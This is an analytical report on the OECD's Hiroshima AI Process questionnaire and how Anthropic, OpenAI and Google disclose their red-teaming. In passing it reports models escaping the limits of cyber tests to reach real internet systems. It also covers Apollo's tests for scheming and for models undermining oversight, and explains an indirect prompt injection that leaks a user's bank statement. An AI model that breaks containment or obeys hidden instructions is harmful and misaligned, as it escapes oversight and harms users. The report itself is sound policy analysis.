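Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire appear under the "HAIP brand", a listing on the OECD's website with their names, logos and reports. Customers who see the brand on a supplier's website can tell that the supplier has completed the questionnaire, but the brand is not an endorsement or a certificate of compliance.

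The OECD can remove an organisation from the listing if its answers are inaccurate or its conduct doesn't match them. This gives companies some reason to be careful, as does the fact that any false statement about testing would be public and under their name. But somebody has to discover the discrepancy, and the OECD has not assigned anyone to look for one. The testers are best placed to notice discrepancies about red-teaming, but they may have signed confidentiality agreements.

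An organisation can also lose its place if it goes more than a year without a new report, though in its announcements the OECD only invites organisations to update their reports annually.

### Version 2.0: more boxes to tick

On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It kept the seven sections but replaced much of the open text with tick boxes. The form now has 31 numbered questions and more than 40 lettered follow-ups, so any time saved comes mainly from ticking boxes instead of writing.

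Organisations first choose one or more roles. A model developer builds and trains models, an application developer builds products on top of them, and a deployer puts those products to use. Symbols beside each question show which roles the OECD recommends it for. The OECD recommends the main question on red-teaming to deployers but not the one on secure testing, so a deployer that doesn't mention secure test environments may still use them.

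In question 2 of the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, organisations tick the practices they use to find and evaluate risks before and after deployment. "Internal red teaming" and "independent third-party red teaming" have separate boxes, and others cover adversarial testing for technical weaknesses, public benchmarks, expert judgement and risks from AI agents. The OECD also asks whether any national AI safety or security institute takes part.

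| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | Free text on testing (1c) | A tick box (2) |
| Outside red-teaming | Free text on outside expertise (1f) | A tick box, and a question on government institutes (2) |
| Decision to release | How tests show that a system is fit to leave development (1c) | Who decides, on what evidence and with what safeguards (2.A) |
| Secure testing | When and how, "if at all" (2c) | Fifteen measures to tick (8), and which team is responsible (8A) |
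| From findings to fixes | How testing informs action (2b) | No single question, but parts of 2.A, 7A and 12 |
| Published results | Whether public documents include them (3a) | A tick box for a summary of results, and a request for links (15.A) |
| Testers, hours, access and right to publish | No question | No question |

The separate boxes improve on 1c and 1f. An organisation can no longer honestly answer the question about outside red-teaming by describing a law professor's advice. An empty box is also easier to interpret than a missing sentence in a long paragraph, because the person filling in the form had the option in front of them, but it does not prove that the organisation has no outside testers. The OECD's staff can now count how many organisations report each practice more easily than they could from open text.

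The drawback is that an organisation no longer has to describe its red-teaming. Under 1c it had to write something about how it tests, however vague. Now the two companies in the earlier example could just tick the same box. Like the G7, the OECD does not define "independent".

A footnote defines red-teaming as emulating an adversary's attacks "against an enterprise's security posture". The definition comes from the EU-US Trade and Technology Council and fits traditional computer security better than it fits much of AI testing. A chemist who tries to get a recipe for a toxic compound out of a chatbot isn't attacking the company's security in any ordinary sense. Most AI developers would presumably still tick the box for her work, but one that read the definition literally might not.

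The question about government institutes is useful but collects little detail. It appears twice in the downloadable form, once under the box for third-party red-teaming and once at the end of question 2, and the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". Neither version asks which institute took part, which model it tested or whether it published anything.

Organisations could give more detail under 2.A, which calls for a written answer. They describe how they decide whether to deploy a system, including who has the authority and what evidence they require. The OECD gives independent external testing as one example of such evidence. A developer could explain that a named executive must read the red team's findings before a release. Organisations could also give more detail under question 4, where "hiring red teamers" counts as one way to encourage people to report risks and a follow-up asks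 for links or details. Six of the seven sections also have room for further comments.

The new question on publication asks for a "summary of results", whereas version 1 asked about results. This is less demanding, but organisations that tick any of the boxes there must now link to the information, so readers can at least check whether the summary exists.

Version 2.0 includes much more about AI agents. Organisations that develop or deploy agents select the controls they use, such as limits on an agent's tools, human approval for sensitive actions, and logs of what the agent does. In question 2, the box for finding risks specific to agents has an instruction to specify the practices, but the two red-teaming boxes do not.

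Many questions also have a field for tools and metrics, which links the form to the OECD's online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. A developer that uses a program to generate attacks can name it there, and other organisations can look it up. This helps most with automated red-teaming, since readers can learn little about the skill of a company's human testers from the software it uses.

Companies that sell in the European Union may already have much of the evidence they need to answer the questionnaire. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, a blog post from September 2026, reports a comparison by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation. The centre found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 touch on requirements in the EU's AI Act or its code of practice, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partly with the EU rules. The overlap is limited for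 outside testing, because signatories to the EU code must normally use independent evaluators, whereas the OECD only asks organisations whether they do.

### Who answered

When the questionnaire opened in February 2025, thirteen companies had pledged to report. The Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google, KDDI, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Salesforce and SoftBank. All except Amazon had a report online by the end of April, and Amazon's followed on 31 October.

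The OECD lists 25 reports for 2025 and, as of 30 November 2026, 35 for 2026. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so readers can compare what these four disclosed in each round. However, a change between the two reports may reflect the new form rather than a new practice.

| Country | 2025 | 2026, to 30 November |
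|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Other countries | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

The number of reports from France equals the overall increase in reports. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of version 2.0, which probably encouraged French companies to take part. No organisation from Italy or the United Kingdom submitted a report in either year, although both countries belong to the G7.

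The list has also become more varied. Large companies filed 18 of the first 24 reports. The 19 newcomers in 2026 include RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and Malt, a marketplace for freelance workers. The most notable newcomer for frontier red-teaming is Cohere, a Canadian company that trains its own language models. Most of the others seem to use AI or build products with it, so the increase from 25 to 35 adds less information about frontier red-teaming than a reader might expect.

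Nine organisations from the first round had not filed again by 30 November: ABEJA, AI21 Labs, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake. TELUS Digital's parent company, TELUS, did file again. By then, all nine had gone more than a year without a new report, so the OECD could remove them from the HAIP brand listing.

Meta, xAI and Mistral AI have not reported in either year. Meta and Mistral AI almost certainly knew about the questionnaire, since both helped to shape it. The OECD (2026) listed Mistral AI among the organisations that had pledged to use version 2.0, along with five of the nine that had not returned: Amazon, ABEJA, KYP.ai, Preferred Networks and SoftBank.

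Pledges have been a weak predictor of who reports. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for prospective participants from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gives the number of pledges as 57. Only about 20 of those organisations had filed reports by the end of November. Some of the others may just be late, as Amazon was in 2025, and the OECD accepts reports at any time.

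Chinese developers are missing too, probably because they aren't eligible. The OECD accepts organisations from its member countries, members of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental initiative now partnered with the OECD), and other places that have signed up to its recommendation on AI. The scheme therefore seems closed to several of the companies that develop the strongest models with downloadable weights.

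### Why the counts differ

Published sources give the number of first-round reports as 19, 20, 24 or 25. Each number was correct at some point, because the OECD kept adding reports after the first deadline.

- 19 is the number in the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, which announced the first reports. Ema and colleagues drew their interviewees from this group.
- 20 includes TELUS Digital, whose report appeared on 28 May 2025. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks*, its analysis from September 2025, covers these 20.
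- 24 adds Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA, which reported between 15 October and 18 November. Bogen and colleagues worked from these 24.
- 25 adds Infosys, whose report appeared on 29 December.

The OECD's background page describes the first round as 25 reports "analysed in" the September study, but five of them did not yet exist when the study came out. Any percentage from that study therefore covers 20 organisations, not including Amazon.

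### The OECD's review of the second round

The OECD has not yet published its full analysis of the 2026 reports. It originally planned to include reports submitted by 1 September 2026, but has moved the deadline to 15 January 2027, according to its 23 November blog post *Inside AI risk management*. Amazon, Mistral AI and others therefore still have time to be included.

Two blog posts give a first look at the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. The second, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* of 1 December, gives an idea of how much tick boxes reveal. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Of these, 20 report specific practices for finding the risks of agents, and 16 describe how agents fit into their wider risk management. Only eight describe assessments that cover the tools, data and systems an agent can reach as well as the model.

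These counts come from companies' own statements, and the items aren't perfectly comparable, but fewer organisations described a practice in detail than reported having one. The same may well be true of red-teaming, where the OECD didn't ask organisations that ticked a box to explain what they had done.

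## Anthropic: answers that point to other pages

Version 1 of the questionnaire had plenty of room for explanation, but Anthropic used very little of it. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is one of the shortest of the first round. It is ten pages long, and much of that is web addresses and the OECD's questions. Bogen and colleagues put Amazon's report at 23 pages and Hitachi's at 18. Anthropic (2025) refers readers to other pages in 36 of its 39 answers. The other three are a "Yes" on the use of incident reports and one paragraph each on staff training and how users learn that they are talking to an AI. All seven boxes for further comments are empty.

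### Where the links lead

Anthropic answers question 1c, on how a company tests a system before it leaves development, in one sentence. It begins "Please see the 'Internal and External Risk Assessments' section of our Transparency Hub" and then gives the section's location. Six answers, including those to 1f (outside expertise) and 2b (how testing informs action), point to that section.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub is a section of its website that describes how the company meets its voluntary commitments. Swift (2024), in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, reported that the hub opened in November 2024 and covered 72 promises from the previous 16 months. Anthropic therefore wrote much of the hub's text before the OECD's questionnaire existed, and for several sets of commitments at once.

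In the archived copy closest to April 2025, Anthropic uses fewer than 300 words to list nine techniques for assessing risks. Two sentences cover red-teaming. Anthropic states that it uses internal and external red-teaming to find vulnerabilities and possible misuse, and gives examples of what the testers look for: deception, jailbreaking (getting a model past its safeguards), unexpected new abilities, and forbidden uses such as fraud and incitement to violence.

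Anthropic says it "may employ" the nine techniques. A reader can't tell which of them it used on a particular model, who the testers were or how long they worked.

The entry on outside evaluators is better because it names the British and American government institutes for AI safety and METR, a research organisation that tests what advanced models can do. Elsewhere on the Hub, Anthropic describes two private bounty programmes, one for model safety and one for security, on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Naming them answers 1f more fully than "leading external experts" would. But the Hub has no information on which models the evaluators tested, what access they had or whether they could publish. In a later post about its work with the two government institutes, Anthropic wrote that deeper access makes red-teaming more effective.

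Some links lead to text that doesn't answer the question. The link for 2b leads to the same nine techniques, which include nothing about what happens after a tester finds a fault. A good example appears further down the page, under a heading on image-based sexual abuse. Specialists at Thorn, a child-safety organisation, advised Anthropic on signals common in grooming, and Anthropic used their advice to update its classifiers and usage policy, train its models further and test later ones. This comes close to answering 2b, but there is no pointer to it in the report. Question 2g is whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. The linked section has "Insider Threat" in its title but doesn't describe such a programme.

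### The answer on secure environments

For 2c, Anthropic refers to a section called "Security During External Testing". Anthropic says there that it protects models with two-party controls, checks on each user's access and multifactor authentication. It also says that internal evaluations run on its own infrastructure, while outside evaluators reach the model through an API, a connection that lets their software send it requests. The API settings prevent Anthropic from storing the content of those outside tests.

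This is specific, but it deals mainly with who can access a model and who keeps the data. It doesn't explain how Anthropic contains a model that might do damage during a test, or cover everyone outside the company who works with its models.

The second omission matters because Anthropic disclosed a gap in its safeguards in its Risk Report of August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's blocking filters for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access, and some of their work was red-teaming. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) adds that the same setting also stopped the logging of messages that the filters would have flagged. The gap began a month after the OECD report, so it doesn't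 make the 2025 answer false, but Anthropic's August 2025 Hub text repeated the same two points while the filters were off on those platforms.

In 2026 Anthropic also disclosed at least four containment failures from cyber evaluations in which Claude had access to the internet. It has since moved its high-risk cyber test environments to stronger isolation, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

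### The answer on published results

Anthropic's firmest statement is its answer to 3a(iii), that "all of the information listed", which includes red-teaming results, is in its public documentation. The answer links to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. On the Hub, Anthropic says that its cards contain the results of safety evaluations and red-teaming, known limitations and information on training.

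Neither the report nor the Hub's page on commitments gives a success rate for any attack, an example of a failure, or a statement that testers found nothing serious. A reader who wants findings has to open a third document, which covers one model.

The table marks the eight testing elements first on the report alone and then with the sections of the Hub that the report names.

| Element | Report alone | With the Hub | Reason for the second mark |
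|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal testing | Linked only | Concrete, in part | Names the Safeguards team, which tests policy topics, but gives no numbers or hours |
| 2. Independent external testing | Linked only | Concrete | Names two government institutes and METR |
| 3. Several methods | Linked only | Concrete | Red-teaming, regular evaluations and policy testing, among others |
| 4. Several checkpoints | Linked only | General | "Defined intervals" and testing before release, with no detail |
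| 5. Secure environments | Linked only | Concrete | Access controls, and separate arrangements for internal and outside tests |
| 6. Listed risks | Linked only | Concrete, in part | Five of the seven areas |
| 7. Documentation and mitigation | Linked only | General | Red-teaming leads to mitigations, but no steps or records |
| 8. Published results | Linked only | Linked only | Refers readers on to the model cards |

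The sixth element omits physical safety, which includes critical infrastructure, and chain reactions. Anthropic studies or sets thresholds for the other five areas, but it doesn't necessarily red-team all of them.

The second column shows that Anthropic had more to report than a link to its home page, but the first column would be the same if it had answered every question with that link.

### The case for answering by link

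By early 2025 Anthropic was listing eight sets of voluntary commitments on the Hub, and many of them cover the same topics. If it wrote a separate answer for each, some would probably go out of date or contradict the others. With a single account of its practices, it has only one text to correct when something changes. Anthropic has used the Hub for other questionnaires too. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, asked about Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, the company referred the group to the Hub's section on monitoring after release.

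Linked pages can also contain more detail than a company would put in a form. The OECD report mentions the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risks, under governance. On the policy's page, Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and that some of them lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. None of the OECD's questions covers where a company fell short of its own testing rules. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The Hub gives only "defined intervals", but a reader who follows the links can find the actual length.

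These are good reasons to include links, but weaker reasons to include only links. The Hub's entries on red-teaming and outside evaluators together have fewer than 100 words. Anthropic could have pasted them into 1c and 1f and linked to the rest, with little extra text to maintain.

### The case against

The pages that a filed report links to can change while the report stays the same. Two later versions of the Hub, which Anthropic dated 28 August 2025 and 23 July 2026, show how much it has changed.

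| Subject | Archived copy, early 2025 | August 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Two sentences | Same text | Same text |
| Named outside evaluators | "We work with" | "We have worked with" | "We have worked with" |
| Bounty for flaws in AI systems | Model safety issues | Vulnerabilities in models | Vulnerabilities in classifier systems |
| When a card or addendum appears | Each new model release | Each new model family | Each new model family |
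| No storage of outside tests' content | Stated without exception | Stated without exception | "When eligible" |

The wording of the red-teaming entry has not changed, perhaps because it was too general to need updating. The changes elsewhere on the page are small, but some would mislead a reader who took the current page for Anthropic's 2025 answer. For example, that reader would conclude that the bounty had covered only classifiers, not the models themselves.

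In its answer filed with the OECD, Anthropic still promises a card or addendum "with each model release", but on the Hub it now promises one only with each model family. This change may clarify the promise more than weaken it, since another line in the early 2025 copy already limited full cards to new families.

Links also become harder to follow. Most lead to the top of the same long page, so readers have to find the right section by name, and Anthropic has since renamed five of the sections the report cites. "Security During External Testing" is now "Cybersecurity During External Testing", which is easy to guess. New material is a bigger problem. Readers who follow the link for 1a, on how the company classifies risks, now find a description of the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published eight months after filing its report.

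Anthropic has partly dealt with this by offering half-yearly archives of the Hub from January 2025, but they don't establish exactly what the page contained on the day of filing. The early 2025 copy is labelled 19 November 2024 but mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025, so somebody edited the text without changing the date.

People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that in March 2025, a month before the OECD report, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said Anthropic had deleted its 2023 White House commitments from its website. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company still intended to honour them. The archived copy of the page lists those commitments, so it was saved either before the deletion or after Anthropic had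 restored them.

Anthropic keeps better records for its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's page lists eight versions with the date each took effect, provides marked-up changes for four of them, and explains the reasons for many of the revisions. A link to a dated version of the Hub would have kept most of the benefits of linking while preserving the record for 2025.

Answers that point to other pages do not help much with comparison, because readers first have to find the relevant passage in a text that Anthropic organised for other purposes and decide which parts count as the answer. Two careful readers could disagree on whether the Thorn example belongs under 2b. Responsibility for accuracy is also less clear, because Anthropic attested to its answers when it filed them but can rewrite the linked text at any time.

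### The second report

The OECD lists a second report from Anthropic, for the second quarter of 2026, with a publication date of 2 October. Version 2.0 has tick boxes, so a link to the Hub can no longer be the entire answer about testing. The OECD still requires links to published results, but they don't have to lead to a dated copy.

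## OpenAI: figures on testers, few on findings

OpenAI filed its report on 15 April 2025, the same day as Anthropic, but wrote out most of its answers. In OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the answer to question 1c takes up about 300 words, and most of the links add detail instead of replacing the answer. The report itself states who tested OpenAI's models, and roughly when, but doesn't describe any flaw that a red team found in them.

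### What OpenAI wrote about its testing

In 1c, OpenAI says it uses human and automated red-teaming before it releases a model. Experts try to make the model cause harm or behave in unexpected ways, and outside organisations such as cybersecurity firms also run tests. OpenAI also uses its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts from many fields. It names four other outside testers: the American and British government institutes for AI safety, METR, and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them.

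OpenAI answers "Yes" to the part of 1f on outside expertise and refers readers back to 1c. This is better than a link to a website because 1c contains the relevant facts and OpenAI can't change it without notice. OpenAI answers the other half of 1f, on how outsiders can report problems, under 1e, where it lists a disclosure policy, a feedback form and a bounty programme on the platform Bugcrowd.

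OpenAI uses "red-teaming" both for testing its models, such as whether ChatGPT would help somebody make a poison, and for testing whether an intruder could break into its systems. The second sense appears under 2a, where OpenAI mentions continuous red-teaming with SpecterOps, a security company that simulates attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. A count of every mention of red-teaming would therefore overstate how much of the report is about models.

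OpenAI answers question 2b, on how tests lead to action, fairly well. After a red team finds a problem, OpenAI may refine the model's instructions, retrain it or add safeguards to the product. Staff document the results, and developers, product teams and risk reviewers then set priorities by impact and feasibility. Under 2h, OpenAI adds that each risk goes into a register and gets an owner.

OpenAI also describes a rule that could stop a release. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model that scores "High" for a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI can deploy it, and one that scores "Critical" needs them before OpenAI can develop it further. OpenAI gives no example of a failure followed from discovery to fix to retest.

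OpenAI says it uses secure environments (2c) for tests of models that few people have seen, tests with sensitive data, and red-team exercises that might leak something. Only approved users have access, and OpenAI logs and monitors what they do. It doesn't say how it would contain a model that acted outside the limits of a test, or whether outside testers work in the same environments.

### What the GPT-4o numbers establish

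The most specific passage in 1c concerns GPT-4o, a 2024 model that handles text, images and sound. OpenAI says it worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers before launch, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. For several months they had access to snapshots of the model saved at successive stages of development.

These numbers show that the outside testing was large and started early. The snapshots matter because early and late tests reveal different things. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* points out that findings from an early version may be out of date by release.

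The testers spoke 45 languages between them, which is also useful to know because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili. But they didn't necessarily test the model in all 45, and in a group of this size, some languages may have had only one or two speakers.

The biggest gap is that OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the testers worked. If 100 people each spent two hours on the model, that would be 200 hours of testing, while 20 people working full-time for two weeks would have done 1,600. Without the hours, its figure could describe either a brief exercise with many people or a very thorough one.

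Testing time was a sensitive subject that month. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's work on preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Readers could have judged that reply better if OpenAI had reported how many hours people and machines spent testing each model.

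OpenAI also doesn't say whether it paid the testers, how serious their findings were, what it fixed or whether any finding delayed the release. In its paper on external red-teaming, OpenAI suggests four things developers might disclose: which versions people tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and examples that influenced decisions. Its answer to the OECD covers the testers' backgrounds and part of the first item, but not the categories or examples.

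### What the system card adds

OpenAI's answer links to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which fills several of these gaps.

| Detail | Report to the OECD | GPT-4o system card |
|---|---|---|
| Number of testers | More than 100 | Also the number in each phase: 10, 30, 65 and 65 |
| Backgrounds | 45 languages, 29 countries | Also fields of expertise, from chemistry to child safety |
| Dates | "Several months before deployment" | Early March to late June 2024 |
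| Access | Various snapshots | What each version could do, and the tool or app that testers used |
| Hours and pay | Not given | Not given |
| Findings | None | Several, some with examples |
| Severity of each finding | Not given | Not given |
| Fixes | None for GPT-4o | Several, some with scores before and after |
| Effect on the release date | Not given | Not given |

The four phases had 170 places in total, so many of the testers probably took part more than once. In the first phase, ten people tried an early version with one message at a time. In the last phase, 65 people held live conversations with near-final versions through the iPhone app, much as customers would.

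The card also describes a finding that led to a fix. During testing, GPT-4o occasionally began imitating the user's voice without being asked. A fraudster could use the same ability to impersonate people. OpenAI responded by training the model on a few approved voices and adding a classifier that cuts off the output if the voice changes.

OpenAI then turned the problem into a repeatable evaluation, in which the classifier caught every meaningful change of voice. As a side effect of the fix, the system sometimes ended conversations unnecessarily, especially in languages other than English. OpenAI's account covers the failure, the remedy, the result and the side effect in a few sentences, which the company could have copied into its answer to 2b.

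Other evaluations in the card compare an early version of GPT-4o with the released one. The early version correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice in 83% of cases, and the released version did so in 98%. Red-teamers' data prompted several of the card's evaluations, although OpenAI doesn't always say which ones.

At launch, OpenAI listed several problems for which its remedies were new or still in development. Testers got the model to repeat false information and produce conspiracy theories aloud, and some worried that an emotional voice would make these more persuasive. Background noise, echoes and interruptions also seemed to weaken the safeguards. It's a pity that none of these problems appear in the report to the OECD, because a company that names unsolved problems gives readers more reason to trust the rest of its account.

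### A year-old example, and not entirely from before the launch

OpenAI's statement that the red-teaming took place "before launching GPT-4o" fits the voice feature better than the model as a whole. According to the dates in the system card, this round of testing ended about six weeks after OpenAI released the text and image features on 13 May 2024. The voice feature, which was the main subject of the tests, came out later.

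METR and Apollo Research also tested GPT-4o only after the text version was public. METR ran it on 86 long tasks and found no significant improvement over GPT-4 in the abilities a model would need to act on its own. Apollo thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, meaning getting round its overseers to pursue a goal. These results are reassuring, but they came too late to influence the decision to release the text version, which is what question 1c is about.

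The example was also old. When OpenAI filed its report, GPT-4o had been public for 11 months, and testing had begun more than a year earlier. OpenAI had since released o1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and two agents, Operator and deep research, all of which appear in its list of system cards. Agents can act on websites or carry out long research tasks, which raises questions that testing a voice feature doesn't answer.

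OpenAI also mentions newer work on o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It says the o1 system card includes findings from Apollo's tests for scheming and METR's tests of autonomy and AI research, but it doesn't repeat the findings. According to OpenAI's paper on external red-teaming, scientists also examined how well the o1 models could plan biological experiments and how they handled laboratory safety. o1 would have been a better main example for readers worried about severe risks, but OpenAI didn't tell the OECD how many testers it had.

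### Which models get a system card

OpenAI answers question 3a(iii), on published results, by describing its system cards in general terms and linking to 12 of them. It says it "typically" publishes a system card for a significant release that advances the frontier of capabilities or presents new risks.

GPT-4.1 is not on the list. OpenAI released the model without a system card on 14 April 2025, the day before it filed the report. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get a separate card.

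Two days after GPT-4.1, OpenAI released two stronger reasoning models, and it did publish a system card for these. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, an internal advisory group concluded that neither model reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 fits the rule it gave the OECD, but that rule seems narrower than the code. The G7 asks for reports on "all new significant releases", and a model can be significant because many businesses build on it, even if a stronger one exists. OpenAI's public statements that month also differed. The Decoder reported that under the updated Preparedness Framework, OpenAI planned to publish its safety reports with each new model launch.

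Even where there was a reasonable case for skipping a full card, OpenAI could have published a one-page addendum with the main test results, which would have taken little work. A full card might repeat a lot of material if the model is weaker than one OpenAI has already tested and uses the same safeguards, but a new model can still fail in new ways.

According to OpenAI's answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), the company also has the final say on what goes into the system cards it does publish. It shows outside evaluators any summary of their work that it plans to publish, but their results from red-teaming before release fall under confidentiality agreements or need OpenAI's prior approval. A card is therefore good evidence of the findings it includes, but it may leave out others.

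### OpenAI's marks on the eight elements

| Element | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal testing | General | "Dedicated teams" look for failures, but OpenAI gives no numbers or hours |
| 2. Independent external testing | Concrete | More than 100 testers for GPT-4o, two government institutes, METR and Apollo |
| 3. Several methods | Concrete | Human and automated red-teaming, and capability evaluations |
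| 4. Several checkpoints | Concrete | Successive snapshots of GPT-4o, and tests from early planning to after release |
| 5. Secure environments | Concrete, in part | Three situations and a list of controls, but nothing on containing a model |
| 6. Listed risks | Concrete, in part | Five of the seven areas |
| 7. Documentation and mitigation | Concrete | A risk register with owners, and capability thresholds that can block a release |
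| 8. Published results | Linked only | Links to 12 system cards, with no results in the report |

OpenAI gets its sixth mark for "model autonomy", counted here as roughly equivalent to the code's entry on self-replication. It doesn't clearly cover physical safety or chain reactions, the same two areas Anthropic left out.

OpenAI does far better than Anthropic on the report alone, where all eight of Anthropic's marks were "linked only". The gap narrows when the linked pages are counted, and it reflects how the two companies filled in the form more than how well they test. OpenAI's second mark is also generous, because the report doesn't show how independent the 100 red-teamers were.

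### Outside testing of OpenAI's 2026 models

OpenAI has since published more about its outside testers than it told the OECD in 2025. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm OpenAI's safety claims or add evidence to them, which is a narrower purpose than looking for whatever might go wrong. In a separate post on its work with the American and British institutes, OpenAI describes joint red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse, security tests of whole products, and quick exchanges to fix the flaws they found. In its 2025 report to the OECD, OpenAI said it had signed voluntary agreements on research and testing with the two institutes in August 2024, but it didn't say what they had tested.

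Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking tasks in July 2026. Irregular, a security firm, also ran hacking tests on OpenAI's models. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of both sets of tests and reached real systems on the internet. The code's call for secure test environments therefore has to apply to outside evaluators' systems as well as the developer's own. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees with outside evaluators on isolation, monitoring and stop conditions.

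The next month, OpenAI named four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles to follow, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives the company time to fix findings before assessors publish them. Computer security researchers have long worked this way, which keeps attackers from learning about a weakness before it's fixed. The public also learns of the problem later, so the length of the delay matters.

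In November, OpenAI went further and announced its first embedded assessments, in which outside researchers work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as participants. The protocols cover a secure on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

Two of the participants have described their terms. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, evaluations or use by OpenAI's staff, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

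Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week visit. Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations and judge how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This is closer to an audit of OpenAI's tests than to red-teaming, but it could reveal blind spots that more red-teamers would miss.

"Six people for four months" is a more useful description than "more than 100 red-teamers" because it gives a rough idea of the amount of work. Apollo also has the right to explain its limits, so readers may learn what it couldn't examine. GPT-4o's red-teamers were more varied, which is better for finding unexpected problems across many languages and subjects.

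NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Many of the safety researchers NPR spoke to said that it fell far short of the promise. The pilot may still improve on earlier testing, even if it gives less access than Altman offered.

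The OECD lists a second OpenAI report, for the third quarter of 2026, as published on 2 October. OpenAI announced the embedded assessments about six weeks after that, so only a later report can include their results. Version 2.0 contains no request for figures on testers, so OpenAI would have to volunteer them, as it did for GPT-4o.

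## Google and Microsoft: how standing red teams are organised

OpenAI's most detailed evidence concerned one round of tests on one model. Google and Microsoft wrote more about the permanent teams that red-team their products and how red-teaming differs from their other tests. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) appeared on 15 April 2025, and Google's report of the same name (2025) followed three days later. Google's PDF version (2025) has 28 pages, while Microsoft's report has about 60 and seems to be the longest of the first round.

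### Google's red teams

In 1c, Google says its evaluations "primarily focus on known risks", while its red-teaming covers both known and unknown risks. The G7 code doesn't distinguish evaluations from red-teaming, so it helps that Google explains how it uses each term.

Google names two internal teams. The AI Red Team imitates attackers that Google's threat analysts have observed, looks for AI features that could cause security problems, and recommends improvements. For example, it might try to make an email assistant leak a customer's messages. The Content Adversarial Red Team (CART) looks for weaknesses before a product launches. Google describes CART in a single sentence, but the name suggests that it concentrates on harmful content, so it might try to make an image generator draw something gruesome.

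Splitting the work makes sense because a good hacker isn't necessarily a good judge of hate speech. But some attacks involve both security and content, such as a hidden instruction on a web page that makes a chatbot abuse its user. Google doesn't explain which team would handle such an attack, or say how many testers either team has, how long they work or how many products they test. In 2g it mentions "several red teams" for its products, services and infrastructure, so there may be more than these two.

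### Using one AI to attack another

Google also trains AI agents to find weaknesses in other AI systems, a practice it calls AI-assisted red-teaming. Its example is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. A user might ask an assistant to summarise her inbox, where one email contains an instruction in white text to send her latest bank statement to a stranger. She has typed nothing harmful, so a filter on her messages won't catch the attack.

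Automation suits this problem well because a program can rewrite the hidden line thousands of times and easily check whether the bank statement left the inbox. With hate speech, by contrast, people may disagree about whether an attack worked.

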